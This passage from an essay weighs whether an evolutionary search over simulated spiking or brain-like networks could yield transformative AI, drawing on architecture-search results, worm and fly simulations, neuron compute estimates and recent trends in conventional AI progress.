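1. The language model wrote programs until 1,080 had passed the checks. About half of its attempts failed, mostly because they were near-copies of earlier designs or didn't run.
2. A second model predicted how well each design would perform, using 21 measurements taken before training.
3. The system chose up to 16 designs that looked promising or unusual and trained them on two tasks, predicting text and evaluating nested lists of operations.
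4. The results became available for choosing parents and making predictions in the next round.

The search trained 151 new designs in about 132 GPU-days. The best, NeuroGate, appeared in the ninth round. After retraining on a larger body of text, it had a perplexity of 26.4. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so lower is better. DeltaNet, the human-designed, non-spiking model that ASI-ARCH started from, scored 27.5, and a direct conversion of DeltaNet to spikes scored 34.5, so the search more than made up for what the conversion had lost. On six tests with long sequences, NeuroGate averaged 85.7%, slightly below DeltaNet's 86.2%.

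NeuroGate adjusts how strongly it updates its memory and how much of its output it passes on, based on how many of its units are spiking. Another design, HomeoResSSM, uses spike activity to scale the contributions of two branches of the network. Real neurons also adjust their responses to keep activity within a useful range, which neuroscientists call homeostasis. LoopMem feeds a summary of its memory back into the gate that controls forgetting.

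The team removed or replaced some of these features and retrained the networks on a smaller text:

| Change | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|
| HomeoResSSM: remove the control by spike activity | 57.5 | 64.4 |
| HomeoResSSM: control it with ordinary inputs instead of spikes | 57.5 | 59.2 |
| NeuroGate: restore a standard function that the search had removed | 57.2 | 63.1 |
| LoopMem: remove the feedback | 60.5 | 69.3 |
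| Non-spiking LoopMem: remove the feedback | 61.3 | 59.7 |

The activity control clearly helps HomeoResSSM, but most of the benefit doesn't depend on spikes, because about three-quarters of it remains when ordinary inputs drive the control. The LoopMem result is more distinctive, because the same feedback helps the spiking version and slightly harms the non-spiking one. The team didn't run the equivalent test on NeuroGate's gates, so we don't know how much the gates contribute to the best result.

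The activity control meets one condition for a rediscovery, since it wasn't on a menu. The language model could write any program that met the constraints, although people had supplied the spikes. Zhao and colleagues examined seven earlier search methods and found that none could have selected this kind of control without an extension. One of them, MSE-NAS, already offers a choice between excitatory and inhibitory neurons, so finding those in its results would tell us very little. However, OpenArchEvo clearly fails the condition about reading, because its language model had learned from human writing and its instructions included a section on "Brain-like characteristics" that encouraged local computation and structures that might reduce firing.

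These hints didn't guarantee the outcome. When the team adapted ASI-ARCH to the same spiking constraint, its best design controlled a gate using the network's internal state instead of its spikes. But that search trained only 39 designs, and each system had only one full run.

Selection also contributed less than one might expect. In smaller searches that the team repeated three times, the best design from the full system had a perplexity of 56.2, compared with 57.5 when the team asked the language model for designs without using evolution or performance predictions. Most of the ability to produce a decent spiking network seems to have come from the starting designs and the language model, which a blind search would not have.

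### Why results from ordinary networks may not carry over

Before the main search, Zhao and colleagues trained 106 designs from ASI-ARCH in both ordinary and spiking versions. Nine spiking versions failed. For the other 97 designs, the correlation between the ordinary and spiking rankings on the text task was only 0.30, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relationship. The two rankings agree on which of two randomly chosen designs is better about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

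Chance differences between training runs probably account for some of the disagreement, but a Neuromorph builder still can't assume that the best designs for ordinary networks will be best for simulated neurons. This limits how much the builder could save by searching ordinary networks first.

Changing the task disrupted the rankings just as much. For the ordinary networks, the correlation between performance on text and on nested lists was also 0.30. For the spiking networks, it was 0.05, so knowing which of two designs was better at one task barely helped predict which was better at the other. This is a bigger problem for a search for general intelligence, because scoring simulated brains on a few convenient tasks may select for performance on those tasks and little else.

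### The dispute over grid cells

Neuroscientists have argued about how much a brain-like result owes to the researcher's choices. Mammals have neurons called grid cells, each of which fires when the animal is at any of many places that form a regular triangular pattern. These cells seem to help with path integration, which means tracking one's position by adding up one's own movements. In 2018, two research groups trained artificial networks on path integration and found units with grid-like responses. The networks learned by gradient descent, not evolution, but the finding suggested that the task alone could lead to the brain's solution.

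Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete challenged this in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022). They trained networks with many different settings and found that the networks usually learned the task without producing grid cells. The cells depended on particular choices, such as the shape of the location signals that researchers trained the networks to output. In their view, researchers had built in much of the result, perhaps without realising it.

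Ben Sorscher and colleagues replied in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* that an earlier theory had already predicted which settings would produce grid cells. They argue that the cells appear reliably in those settings and that their absence in others is expected. *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026), a review of theories of grid cells, cites both papers, along with later work on grid cells that form without path integration and on virtual agents that use other cells to track their position.

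The reply defends the theory well, but it doesn't help a blind search much. Both sides accept that grid cells appear under some settings and not others. Someone who knows the theory can choose the right settings, but a Neuromorph builder would be searching because no such theory exists for most of the brain. However, the networks without grid cells could still keep track of their position. A search that rewards performance wouldn't favour the brain's solution over another that works equally well, so a failure to find grid cells wouldn't mean the search had failed.

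## How much biological detail a working network needs

A search can discard any feature of a simulated brain that doesn't help, but it can't add one that the builder's program can't represent, so the builder has to decide in advance how much biology to include. The easiest place to find out how much is enough is a very small brain. In 2021 Rohin Shah asked Kokotajlo why nobody had produced a simulated worm if Neuromorph had a good chance of working. The nematode *Caenorhabditis elegans* is about a millimetre long and has 302 neurons, and biologists published its wiring diagram in 1986.

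### The worm test

Shah imagined a search with 100 generations of 100 worms, each of which lives for one simulated day:

302 neurons × 1.2 × 10^6 FLOP/s × 86,400 seconds × 10,000 worms = 3.1 × 10^17 FLOP.

The arithmetic is right, and Shah's price of about $3 is right if a dollar buys 10^17 FLOP. One modern AI chip running at 10^15 FLOP/s would finish the computation in about five minutes.

But this estimate covers only the neurons, and a worm also needs a body. BAAIWorm, a detailed worm simulation from 2024, runs its virtual body in about real time, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. At that speed, simulating 10,000 days would take one computer about 27 years, or 100 computers 100 days. Shorter tests would greatly reduce that time, since a worm can find food in minutes. The search would cost far more than $3, but a university laboratory could still afford it, so Shah's question still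 applies.

Kokotajlo answered that a worm may be harder to simulate per neuron than a person. Every worm has the same 302 neurons in the same places, so its genes could in principle specify each neuron individually, while the human genome is far too small to do this for a human brain.

Shah thought this could be true but gave it little weight. Perhaps a worm's genes mostly determine how many neurons it has and how they connect, which a builder can copy from the wiring diagram, while human genes encode expectations about the world that nobody knows how to copy. Or a worm may be simple enough to need only one type of neuron. Even if worm neurons were 100 times harder to simulate, the search would cost only $300. Kokotajlo agreed that the extra computation was probably no more than about a thousandfold, but said a problem can be difficult without needing much computation.

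Biology supports Kokotajlo on one of these points and weakens his case on another. *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (2026) describes substantial diversity among the worm's 302 neurons, which are not all of one type. But Zanichelli and colleagues report that as many as 40% to 50% of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex, although mostly the same neurons touch each other. Genes evidently don't determine every connection, and many different wirings produce a healthy worm. That is encouraging for an evolutionary search, which depends on there being many designs that work.

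Kokotajlo also suspected that researchers had been trying to copy the worm accurately, when Neuromorph only has to produce something competent. A crude network that wriggled towards food would teach biologists little, so perhaps nobody had bothered to search for one. Shah pointed out that a 2005 project had used a genetic algorithm, a type of evolutionary search, so researchers did know about the method. Kokotajlo said this project might already count as a success, depending on how worm-like the result was. The standard he suggested was a network of 302 neurons that could move around by wriggling, avoid damage and approach food. They talked about betting on whether this could be done, but Shah didn't think reading the literature would be worth the time.

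### What searches for worms have found

The 2005 project, by Suzuki and colleagues, simulated how a worm controls its movements. The team lacked measurements of many of the worm's electrical properties, so they used the search to estimate the missing values, much as Kokotajlo later proposed for a human brain.

Later searches concentrated on single circuits. *Information flow through a model of the C. elegans klinotaxis circuit* (2015) describes a search that modelled the circuit a worm uses to steer towards an attractive chemical. A genetic algorithm set the model's 20 unknown parameters, scoring each candidate by how well it steered in a simulated dish. The worm started 4.5 cm from where the chemical was most concentrated, facing in a random direction, and had 500 seconds to get there. The researchers kept 27 networks that scored at least 0.75, which means that the worm's average distance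 from that point over the whole test was at most a quarter of its starting distance.

*Potential role of a ventral nerve cord central pattern generator* (2017) applies the same approach to crawling. Biologists knew which motor neurons connect to which in a unit that repeats along the worm's body, but not which synapses excite and which inhibit, or how strong they are. The researchers used an evolutionary algorithm to set these properties so that the circuit would produce the rhythms seen in worms crawling forwards and backwards. They ran it many times from different random starts to collect as many solutions as possible.

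*Information theoretic analysis of computational models* (2021) reviews work of this kind by Olivares and colleagues, who found several circuits that generated the rhythm in different ways. In the most common solution, neurons on the worm's back set the rhythm and drove those on its belly. Experiments on real worms later supported the idea that this part of the nervous system can produce a rhythm by itself. Having several solutions is a problem for a biologist, because only one of them can be the worm's, but it helps a Neuromorph builder, who can use any circuit that works.

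Searches have produced networks that pass parts of Kokotajlo's test, but those searches were much easier than the one Shah described. People had already worked out which neurons belonged to the circuit, and the search had perhaps a few dozen numbers to set. None of these projects searched over the whole nervous system and scored it on everything a worm does, which also includes learning to associate smells with food, switching between exploring and staying put, and sleeping. The lack of a complete simulated worm is therefore weak evidence against Neuromorph. The successes are also only weak evidence for it, especially since researchers seldom publish searches that fail.

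### Models built from measurements

Other researchers start from as much biological data as they can get. Three recent examples are a model of the fly's motion vision (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024, *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*), a model of a fly's entire brain and nerve cord (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026, *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*), and BAAIWorm. The models differ in how much of each was measured and how much was fitted.

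| Model | Taken from measurements | Fitted | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAAIWorm | wiring, cell shapes, muscles, electrical recordings from five neurons | synapse properties, to match recorded brain activity | over half the neurons; chemical messengers called neuropeptides; most behaviour |
| Fly motion vision | wiring between 64 types of cell; which synapses excite or inhibit | 734 numbers, to detect motion in films | electrical synapses; chemicals that change how neurons respond; other visual tasks |
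| Whole fly | wiring of brain and nerve cord; predicted transmitter of each neuron | nothing new; an earlier team had set one number, the strength of a synapse | electrical synapses; spontaneous activity; electrical differences between neurons |

BAAIWorm simulates 136 neurons, each divided into compartments less than two thousandths of a millimetre long. *The embodied brain* (2026) notes that it reproduces the zigzag path real worms follow towards an attractive target. When its developers removed the neurons' branches, or the connections between them, the worm had trouble moving forward. They had fitted the model with these details in place, so the result doesn't show that a working worm needs them. A search over networks without them might have found another way to crawl.

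Projects that try to model the whole worm have made less progress. *Neuromechanical Modeling of Nematode C. elegans via Modular Integration and Deep Learning* describes modWorm, which uses the complete wiring diagram and crawls forwards or backwards when the researcher stimulates the right neurons or pushes the body. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, simulates all 302 neurons with Hodgkin–Huxley-type equations. Its *DD002* (2026) defines success as crawling that arises from the simulated neurons and stays within 15% of measurements from real worms. A simulated worm that crawled well but differently from real worms would fail this test, which fits Kokotajlo's suspicion.

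Accuracy also takes much more data than competence. Simeon and colleagues trained networks to predict a worm's brain activity using recordings from 284 animals, and the predictions held up for about 20 time steps of 0.7 seconds each. Reaching 180 steps would take recordings from about 8,400 worms, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. Part of the difficulty is that the wiring diagram doesn't fully show how signals travel. Another team stimulated worm neurons and recorded how others responded, across 23,433 pairs. The signals often differed from what the wiring predicted, because neurons also release chemicals, including neuropeptides, that reach cells they don't touch. No worm simulation includes neuropeptides yet.

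### How far the wiring goes in a fly

Lappalainen and colleagues' model has 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections, but only 734 adjustable parameters, because cells of the same type share them. Without the wiring diagram, the team would have had to fit over a million. The neurons are very simple, with no spikes and mostly a single compartment each. The team trained the network by gradient descent to detect motion in film clips.

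The team then compared the simulated cells with recordings from 26 earlier studies, none of which it had used in training. Together, the ten best of its 50 trained networks correctly predicted whether each of 32 types of cell responds more to light increasing or decreasing. They also picked out the two groups of cells known to detect the direction of motion. Merging all the cell types into three broad classes made the predictions about as poor as those of a network with random settings. In this circuit, then, the differences between types seem to matter more than each cell's fine electrical detail.

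That comparison measures how closely the network resembles a fly, but a Neuromorph builder cares only about performance on the task. As with grid cells, networks without the animal's own mechanism performed almost as well. The average error was 5.297 in networks where one motion-detecting cell correctly preferred upward motion, 5.316 where it preferred downward motion, and 5.357 where it had no preference.

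Minnick and colleagues turned the wiring of one fly into an untrained network of 172,433 spiking units, all with the same electrical properties, and put it in a simulated body. Across nine arenas with obstacles, the simulated fly reached 95% of 32 odour sources. When the team shuffled the wiring but kept each neuron's number of connections and whether they excite or inhibit, it reached 18%. A random walk reached about 7%.

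This is weaker evidence than it sounds that a rough copy of a brain can work without any search, because people wrote an important part of the navigation by hand. Most of the steering comes from a fixed rule that compares the odour on the fly's left and right. The network mainly contributes the decision to approach, in the form of a number that is positive when neurons for approach are more active than neurons for avoidance. After the team removed the brain region that produces this number, the fly reached none of the three sources in a smaller test. When the team then fixed the number at a positive value, the fly reached all three.

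Tests without the body are more informative because they don't depend on the steering rule. Of 15 pathways whose function biologists already knew, seven behaved as expected. For instance, simulated sugar activated a neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts, and a bitter taste suppressed it. Some of the failures had a clear cause. The neuron that triggers an escape jump couldn't activate its muscle neuron, because in a real fly the two are also joined by an electrical synapse, which the wiring diagram doesn't record. Adding that connection by hand fixed the problem. Certain steering neurons failed because they work by reducing activity on one side of the body, and the simulated network had no activity at rest to reduce.

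The learning experiment is the most useful for judging a search. In real flies, 5% to 10% of the cells in a region that stores memories of odours respond to any one odour. In the simulation, 68% responded, and many of them stayed active with no odour present. The team trained the simulated fly by weakening certain synapses whenever a punishment signal arrived. Afterwards the fly avoided the odour, but it did so just as much when the punishment had come without the odour. When the team reduced the strength of one class of connections to 15% of its original value, about 6% of the cells responded, and the fly learned to avoid the odour only when odour and punishment came together.

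Changing one number turned a network that only appeared to learn into one that did learn. A search could easily have varied that number, but a fitness function that counted only how many trained flies avoided the odour would have scored the faulty and corrected networks equally, since none of 20 flies reached the source in either case. Minnick and colleagues knew to run the extra test, and which connections to adjust, because biologists had studied this circuit for decades.

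A trained interface can hide a brain model's faults even better, as in the videos of "fly brains" playing games. Minnick and colleagues mention an experiment that connected a worm's wiring to a fly's body through a network trained to imitate real flies. The body walked like a fly, but a random network could have done everything the worm's wiring did.

### What a more realistic neuron costs

A search could avoid some of these problems by simulating more detail, but it could then test fewer candidates with the same computing power. The simplest spiking models treat a neuron as a single point, and Hodgkin–Huxley models add its membrane channels. Multicompartment models also divide the cell into sections, so a signal can fade or combine with others as it travels along a branch.

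The table uses Shulman and Bostrom's estimates of the compute needed per neuron, plus two newer estimates for mouse neurons from Zanichelli and colleagues. The last column shows how many years of life 10^35 FLOP could simulate for a brain of 100 billion neurons.

| Model of a neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | Brain-years for 10^35 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Very simple point neuron | 1,000 | 32 trillion |
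| Point neuron, newer estimate | 300,000 | 110 billion |
| Hodgkin–Huxley | 1.2 million | 26 billion |
| Five compartments, newer estimate | 4 million | 8 billion |
| Many compartments | 10^9 to 10^10 | 3 million to 30 million |

The two estimates for a point neuron differ by a factor of 300, so the label "point neuron" is a poor guide to how much computation a model needs. Much depends on how often the computer updates each cell and how it handles the signals arriving at thousands of synapses.

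Memory may be a tighter limit than speed. Zanichelli and colleagues allow 15 to 30 kilobytes per mouse neuron. At that rate, a human-sized brain would need at least 1.5 petabytes, the memory of about 5,000 of the largest AI chips they mention. That is roughly in line with the Fudan University simulation, which used 14,000 GPUs. Without the extra memory in Kokotajlo's thought experiment, a real builder would have to run candidates in small batches.

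In *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), Beniaguev, Segev and London trained artificial networks to imitate a detailed simulation of one large neuron from the cortex, predicting its spikes to the millisecond. This took a network of five to eight layers. When they removed the NMDA receptors from the simulated cell, a network with a single hidden layer was enough. These receptors let nearby inputs on a branch of the neuron reinforce each other, so much of the complexity came from the branches.

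Later work makes it much less likely that replacing a brain requires a deep network for every neuron, which is how people sometimes read this result. Spieler and colleagues designed an artificial neuron with several slowly fading memories and a simple version of branches. It matched the same detailed simulation with under 10,000 adjustable parameters, while the earlier networks needed millions, partly because their design was poorly suited to imitating a neuron. Updating the artificial neuron every millisecond would take very roughly 20 million FLOP/s, at least 50 times less than a model with many compartments.

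Both experiments measured how hard it is to imitate a neuron exactly, but a working brain may not need that much precision. If most of a cell's responses don't affect what the animal does, a search could do without them. Carlsmith makes a similar point in his 2020 report on the brain's computation. Estimates based on the brain suggest how much computing power would be enough, not the minimum needed, and they assume someone already has the right software, "which may be very hard to create".

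### What the genome limits

The genome is far too small to list the brain's connections, so it can hold only compact rules for wiring a brain. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador is the best-known advocate of the view that those rules account for much of what animals can do. Zador, Richards and colleagues (2022) argue in *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence* that animals are born with most of the skills they need, or pick them up after very little experience. They suggest that AI researchers take advantage of the optimisation that evolution has already done.

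The fly's visual system suggests how compact such rules can be. Lappalainen and colleagues needed only one adjustable number for every 62 neurons to model it, because the same cell types repeat across the eye. However, they took the wiring from microscope images, and a builder without a complete scan would also need rules to generate the wiring.

The genome sets an upper limit on how much Neuromorph's search has to find, but not a very low one. The part of the human genome that evolution has conserved is about 120 megabytes, 600 times the roughly 200 kilobytes that the search could extract from its scores. Shah pointed out that much of this DNA has nothing to do with the brain, but even 1% of it would be six times what the search could supply. The scan and the builders' knowledge of neurons would have to provide the rest, unless a much shorter recipe is enough. It might be, since Byrnes guesses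 that laying out the cortex takes at most a few thousand bits, though his figure leaves out the learning rule.

The genome can also be short because it relies on chemistry that it doesn't have to encode. A gene specifies a protein, and the laws of physics determine how the protein folds and what it does in a growing cell. A builder who doesn't simulate the chemistry must replace it with other rules, which could well be longer.

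A short program for growing a network isn't necessarily easy to find, either. Nisioti and colleagues compared evolving such programs with evolving every weight directly. A growth program's length doesn't depend on the size of the network, so the search has fewer numbers to set. Yet in two running tasks, evolving the weights directly produced fast runners much sooner, and in one of them the growth program needed about 10,000 generations to catch up. A small change to a growth program alters many connections at once, which helps if the program already works but makes early progress erratic. The networks had at most 100 neurons, and growth programs should have a bigger advantage in larger ones, where evolving every weight soon becomes impossible.

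### Whether brains can be taken apart this way

All of this assumes that a brain consists of a design and settings that a builder can separate and vary. Romain Brette, in *‘The Brain, In Theory,’ an excerpt* (2026), rejects the related idea that the brain is a computer that evolution programmed. Programming means setting a thing's adjustable parts with a goal in mind. Evolution has no goals, and it can't set a particular synapse, because the genome contains no map of the synapses or even of the brain's regions. A mutation is more likely to make the whole brain larger or fold it differently. Brains don't program themselves by learning either, because their connections change only in certain ways; a cat, for example, can't rewire itself to play chess.

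Brette also criticises a common argument based on the power of artificial networks. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts showed that a network of simple on–off units can compute any logical function if someone chooses the right connection strengths. But transistors can also compute anything if someone wires them correctly, and nobody would call a pile of transistors a computer. In an artificial network, the modeller decides which quantities are fixed parameters and which change as the network runs. A brain has no such division, because its connection strengths keep changing along with everything else.

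A Neuromorph builder can accept most of this. The builder needs a programmable simulation, not a programmable brain, and in a simulation someone does choose what to vary and what to reward. Brette describes evolution as the selection of random and mostly unspecific changes, which also fairly describes the builder's plan.

Engineers have also had great success using ideas from the brain while leaving out nearly all the biology. Zador and colleagues trace convolutional networks to studies of how cats see, yet these networks have no membranes, neurotransmitters or spikes. This example shows that some details can be left out. It doesn't show that an evolutionary search could identify which ones, because people chose what to keep, with some understanding of what the circuit was for. Zador and colleagues call identifying the important details the greatest challenge for their field, and Zanichelli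 and colleagues consider the question of which details matter unresolved even for copying a brain.

Brette's point about parameters is still a useful warning. Anything the builder fixes for a whole simulated life can't change with experience, however long the search runs. Minnick and colleagues' fly could learn only at the synapses they had allowed to weaken. Similarly, an escape jump depends on an electrical synapse, so if the program has none, the search can only look for another way to produce the jump. The fewer kinds of parts the builder provides, the more of the computing budget will go to finding such substitutes.

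## Whether conventional networks make the search unnecessary

Engineers built the world's most capable AI systems by borrowing a few ideas from the brain and ignoring the rest. This suggests that conventional scaling could be a simpler route to transformative AI than Neuromorph. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a November 2026 essay by the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives a simplified account of the method. A company builds a large computer and uses it to train a model to predict a huge amount of text, a stage called pretraining. It then draws out the model's abilities with other methods, such as reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results. If this is enough to produce transformative AI, nobody needs to search over simulated brains, even if such a search would work.

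### What these networks can do now

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures progress by "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models have reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's tasks, which mostly involve software. The figure was about an hour in March 2025, and it now doubles about every 3.6 months. If that continued, models would reach a month of full-time work in under ten months and a year of such work in under two years.

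A computer can check the answers to these tasks, but much real work can't be checked that way. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show far shorter horizons on everyday research work. OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% reliability also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. The slow growth is a more serious problem for forecasters than the shorter horizons, because the doubling time would stay the same if messy work shortened every model's horizon by the same factor.

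Still, the abilities are real, and they took surprisingly little computation. Pachocki writes that OpenAI's models have begun to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. According to IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, which is about a billionth of what the full Neuromorph search would take.

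### Two claims in one question

Progress in conventional networks bears very differently on the claim that an evolutionary search could produce transformative AI and on the claim that AI can do without the brain's details. It strongly supports the second claim. The leading models use no brain scans and simulate no membrane channels or hormones, yet they do work that until recently only skilled people could do. This doesn't settle the matter, because they haven't yet changed the world as much as the industrial revolution did. But anyone who thinks fine biological detail is essential now has to say which further abilities depend on it.

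The progress of conventional networks is weak evidence about evolutionary search, because people invented the transformer and gradient descent sets its weights. Companies may have used automated searches to tune parts of their models without telling anyone, but no leading model is known to have come from a blind search over designs. So far this fits Byrnes's view that people will do the designing, though he also expected them to need a new learning algorithm.

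Human engineers are also a strong competitor for any search. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates of how quickly better methods reduce the computation needed for training, ranging from just under threefold to fourfold a year. At threefold a year, ten years of ordinary engineering would reduce the computation by a factor of 59,000. A Neuromorph builder who waited for computers to become fast enough would probably find that conventional AI had advanced a long way.

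None of this is evidence that the search would fail. Kokotajlo valued Neuromorph partly as insurance in case language models stopped improving, so it could have been worthwhile even if they kept improving. The case for a search now depends mostly on whether conventional networks lack something that greater size and more training won't supply.

### Learning from little data

One candidate is data efficiency. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on more than 15 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. A child who hears 20,000 words a day for 18 years hears about 130 million words, roughly 100,000 times fewer.

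Children also learn from sight and touch, so the comparison exaggerates the difference. But people born blind learn to speak and reason without most of that extra data. Evolution also gives people a head start, though the genome is too small to hold much knowledge of the world. If the head start explains the difference, much of that head start must lie in how the brain is arranged and how it learns, which is what Neuromorph is meant to find.

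A better reply is that an AI company needs to train a model on the data only once, and can then run as many copies as it has chips for. If 100,000 copies do useful work, that is about 150 million tokens of training data per copy, roughly what one person hears while growing up. A trained model can also pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, and later models are much better at this than GPT-3 was. So the inefficiency may matter only in work that is very different from anything in the training data, where a company can't gather enough examples.

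Some evidence suggests that models improve fastest where they can get plenty of practice. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that progress on three of four measures of AI capability had sped up around the time the first reasoning models appeared. Reasoning models are trained, largely by reinforcement learning, to work through a problem at length before answering. Progress on the fourth measure, WeirdML V2, was linear throughout. In that test, a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers hadn't focused their reinforcement learning on this kind of set-up. The result gives some reason for concern about how well models learn from few attempts, but it isn't strong evidence of a fixed limit, because the models were still improving.

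### Learning that lasts

The other candidate is continual learning, the ability to keep building on experience. Byrnes doubted that a model with fixed weights could do this. A person gets much better at a job over six months, whereas a language model can normally draw only on the text in its context and any notes it has saved.

We might expect such a system to do well on short projects and fall behind on long ones. METR (2026) describes a similar pattern, in which AI agents outperform people when both have a small budget but do worse when both have a large one. People keep finding improvements after the agents have largely stopped. Poor memory could explain this, but so could a shortage of original ideas or bad judgement about which ideas to pursue.

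The strongest reply is that time horizons grew from one hour to 27 without any public sign that developers had solved continual learning. With each doubling, fewer jobs seem to need lasting changes to the weights. Developers also train new models every few months and can include records of the old models' work. This is a slow form of continual learning for the whole fleet, much like the periodic retraining Shah had suggested.

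That might be enough for software, where records are plentiful and a lesson learned once can help every copy of the AI. It seems less promising for an AI that runs a particular company for years, since much of what it learns there will be useless elsewhere. Nobody has measured how much of the economy depends on such learning, so both sides are largely guessing about whether AI could be transformative without it.

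### A small brain-inspired network

Researchers who think something is missing can also borrow an idea directly from the brain, without a search. The startup Pathway did this with a family of networks called BDH. In the original 2025 design, connections strengthen temporarily when the units they join are active together, and the network uses these changes as its short-term memory. In August 2026, Pathway's BDH-CQ solved almost 30% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 with 150 million parameters, less than a thousandth as many as GPT-3. Each puzzle shows a few small coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

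This is a good result for such a small network on a test designed to measure learning from few examples. But the network still failed on about 70% of the puzzles, and OpenAI's o3 had scored above 75% in late 2024, using far more computation. We also can't tell from success with coloured grids whether the same network could learn a language or a profession from little data, or whether its advantage would last as it grew.

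BDH-CQ is some evidence that brain-inspired features can make a network more efficient, but Pathway's researchers chose those features, so it isn't evidence that a search would find them. If anything, it suggests an alternative to Neuromorph that would take fewer resources, in which people pick one promising mechanism at a time and add it to a network that already works.

### When AI does the searching

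The choice between human design and automated search has become less clear since AI systems began doing AI research. When an AI agent's change to a training program helps, the next agent can start from the improved version. This creates an outer loop like ASI-ARCH's, with informed guesses instead of random mutations.

A public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun shows how such a loop works. Contestants try to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight GPUs, and each new record becomes the starting point for the next. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* (2026) reports that 82 improvements since May 2024 have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. People made most of these improvements, but METR (2026) noted that by April 2026 AI agents had set four recent records. Some of the contest's methods also work in far larger models. For instance,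 the developers of Kimi K2 adopted Muon, a method for adjusting weights.

METR used the speedrun to compare what people and agents achieve for the same money. It calculated from interviews with two leading contributors and an AI model's estimates that people need about 16 hours of work, worth about $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed. Most of that time goes into ideas that fail. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run to improve on a record from March 2026. The apparent gains of two older models turned out to be noise. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, which people could have achieved for roughly $2,500 and $3,750. The contest's maintainer considered about 70% of the agents' ideas usable in principle, but many weren't very original.

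Those models are already out of date. By November, Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people tested on coding and optimisation tasks. It is also hard to tell how much an agent discovers for itself, because relevant ideas may already be in its training data, as METR warns.

Informed guesses still have to be tested, which takes compute. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help little in small models and become valuable only in large ones. In his invented example, a new design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. With GPT-6 Astra's estimated 10^27 FLOP, a company could run ten million tests at the smaller size but only a hundred at the larger. The small tests might miss the design's value, and a hundred large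 tests allow little blind search. An agent that understands why a design should improve with size has a big advantage, because it can choose the few ideas to test at large scale. Davidson expects the problem to slow AI-run research only slightly.

Pachocki thinks this kind of research could speed up suddenly. Once OpenAI's models reached a certain level, they began solving open mathematical problems one after another, and he thinks a similar series of advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027. He points out that researchers have often missed simple insights for years, which fits Kokotajlo and Byrnes's shared hope that the recipe for general intelligence is short. But Pachocki notes that deep learning depends more on experiments than mathematics does, and experiments take time and computing power however good the ideas are.

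This merging of the two routes supports automated search in general more than it supports Neuromorph. An informed search needs a capable AI to make the guesses, and so far such AI has come from conventional networks. The search can improve on those networks, and might find the learning algorithm they lack, but it can't replace them as the starting point.

### Why pretraining loss fell faster in 2026

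If automated search were already transforming AI, its effects might show up in pretraining loss. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI published its models' losses on a fixed sample of its own code. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began producing the mathematical results. Assuming the usual natural logarithms, these losses are equivalent to choosing among about 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1 equally likely tokens, respectively.

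Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Reducing loss from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

OpenAI's Pachocki attributes most of this to long-term research and investment in computing, and a smaller part to automation, although he adds that AI has made "meaningful design contributions" to the most recent models. He doesn't mention evolutionary search. Cotra and Denain's lines measure how sharply the trend changed, but a change in slope isn't enough to show whether automated research, human research or larger computers caused it.

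In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a commenter called gw offers a more detailed explanation that doesn't involve automation. gw argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated human research at once. It also had a lot of computing power that it hadn't been able to use. The timing fits, because the change in slope coincides with a model that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as the result of two years of research. This is a guess from public information, but it agrees with Pachocki's account. If it is right, some of the fall was a one-off catch-up.

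The measurement method may also exaggerate the change. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4o divides text into tokens differently from GPT-4. If each new token covers more text, it is harder to predict, so an uncorrected comparison would hide some of the progress before 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the graph's shape is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it but considers it possible.

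Loss also misses a large part of what makes a model useful. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. His figures for OpenAI's models, which IT之家 reports, show how much this matters:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
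| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

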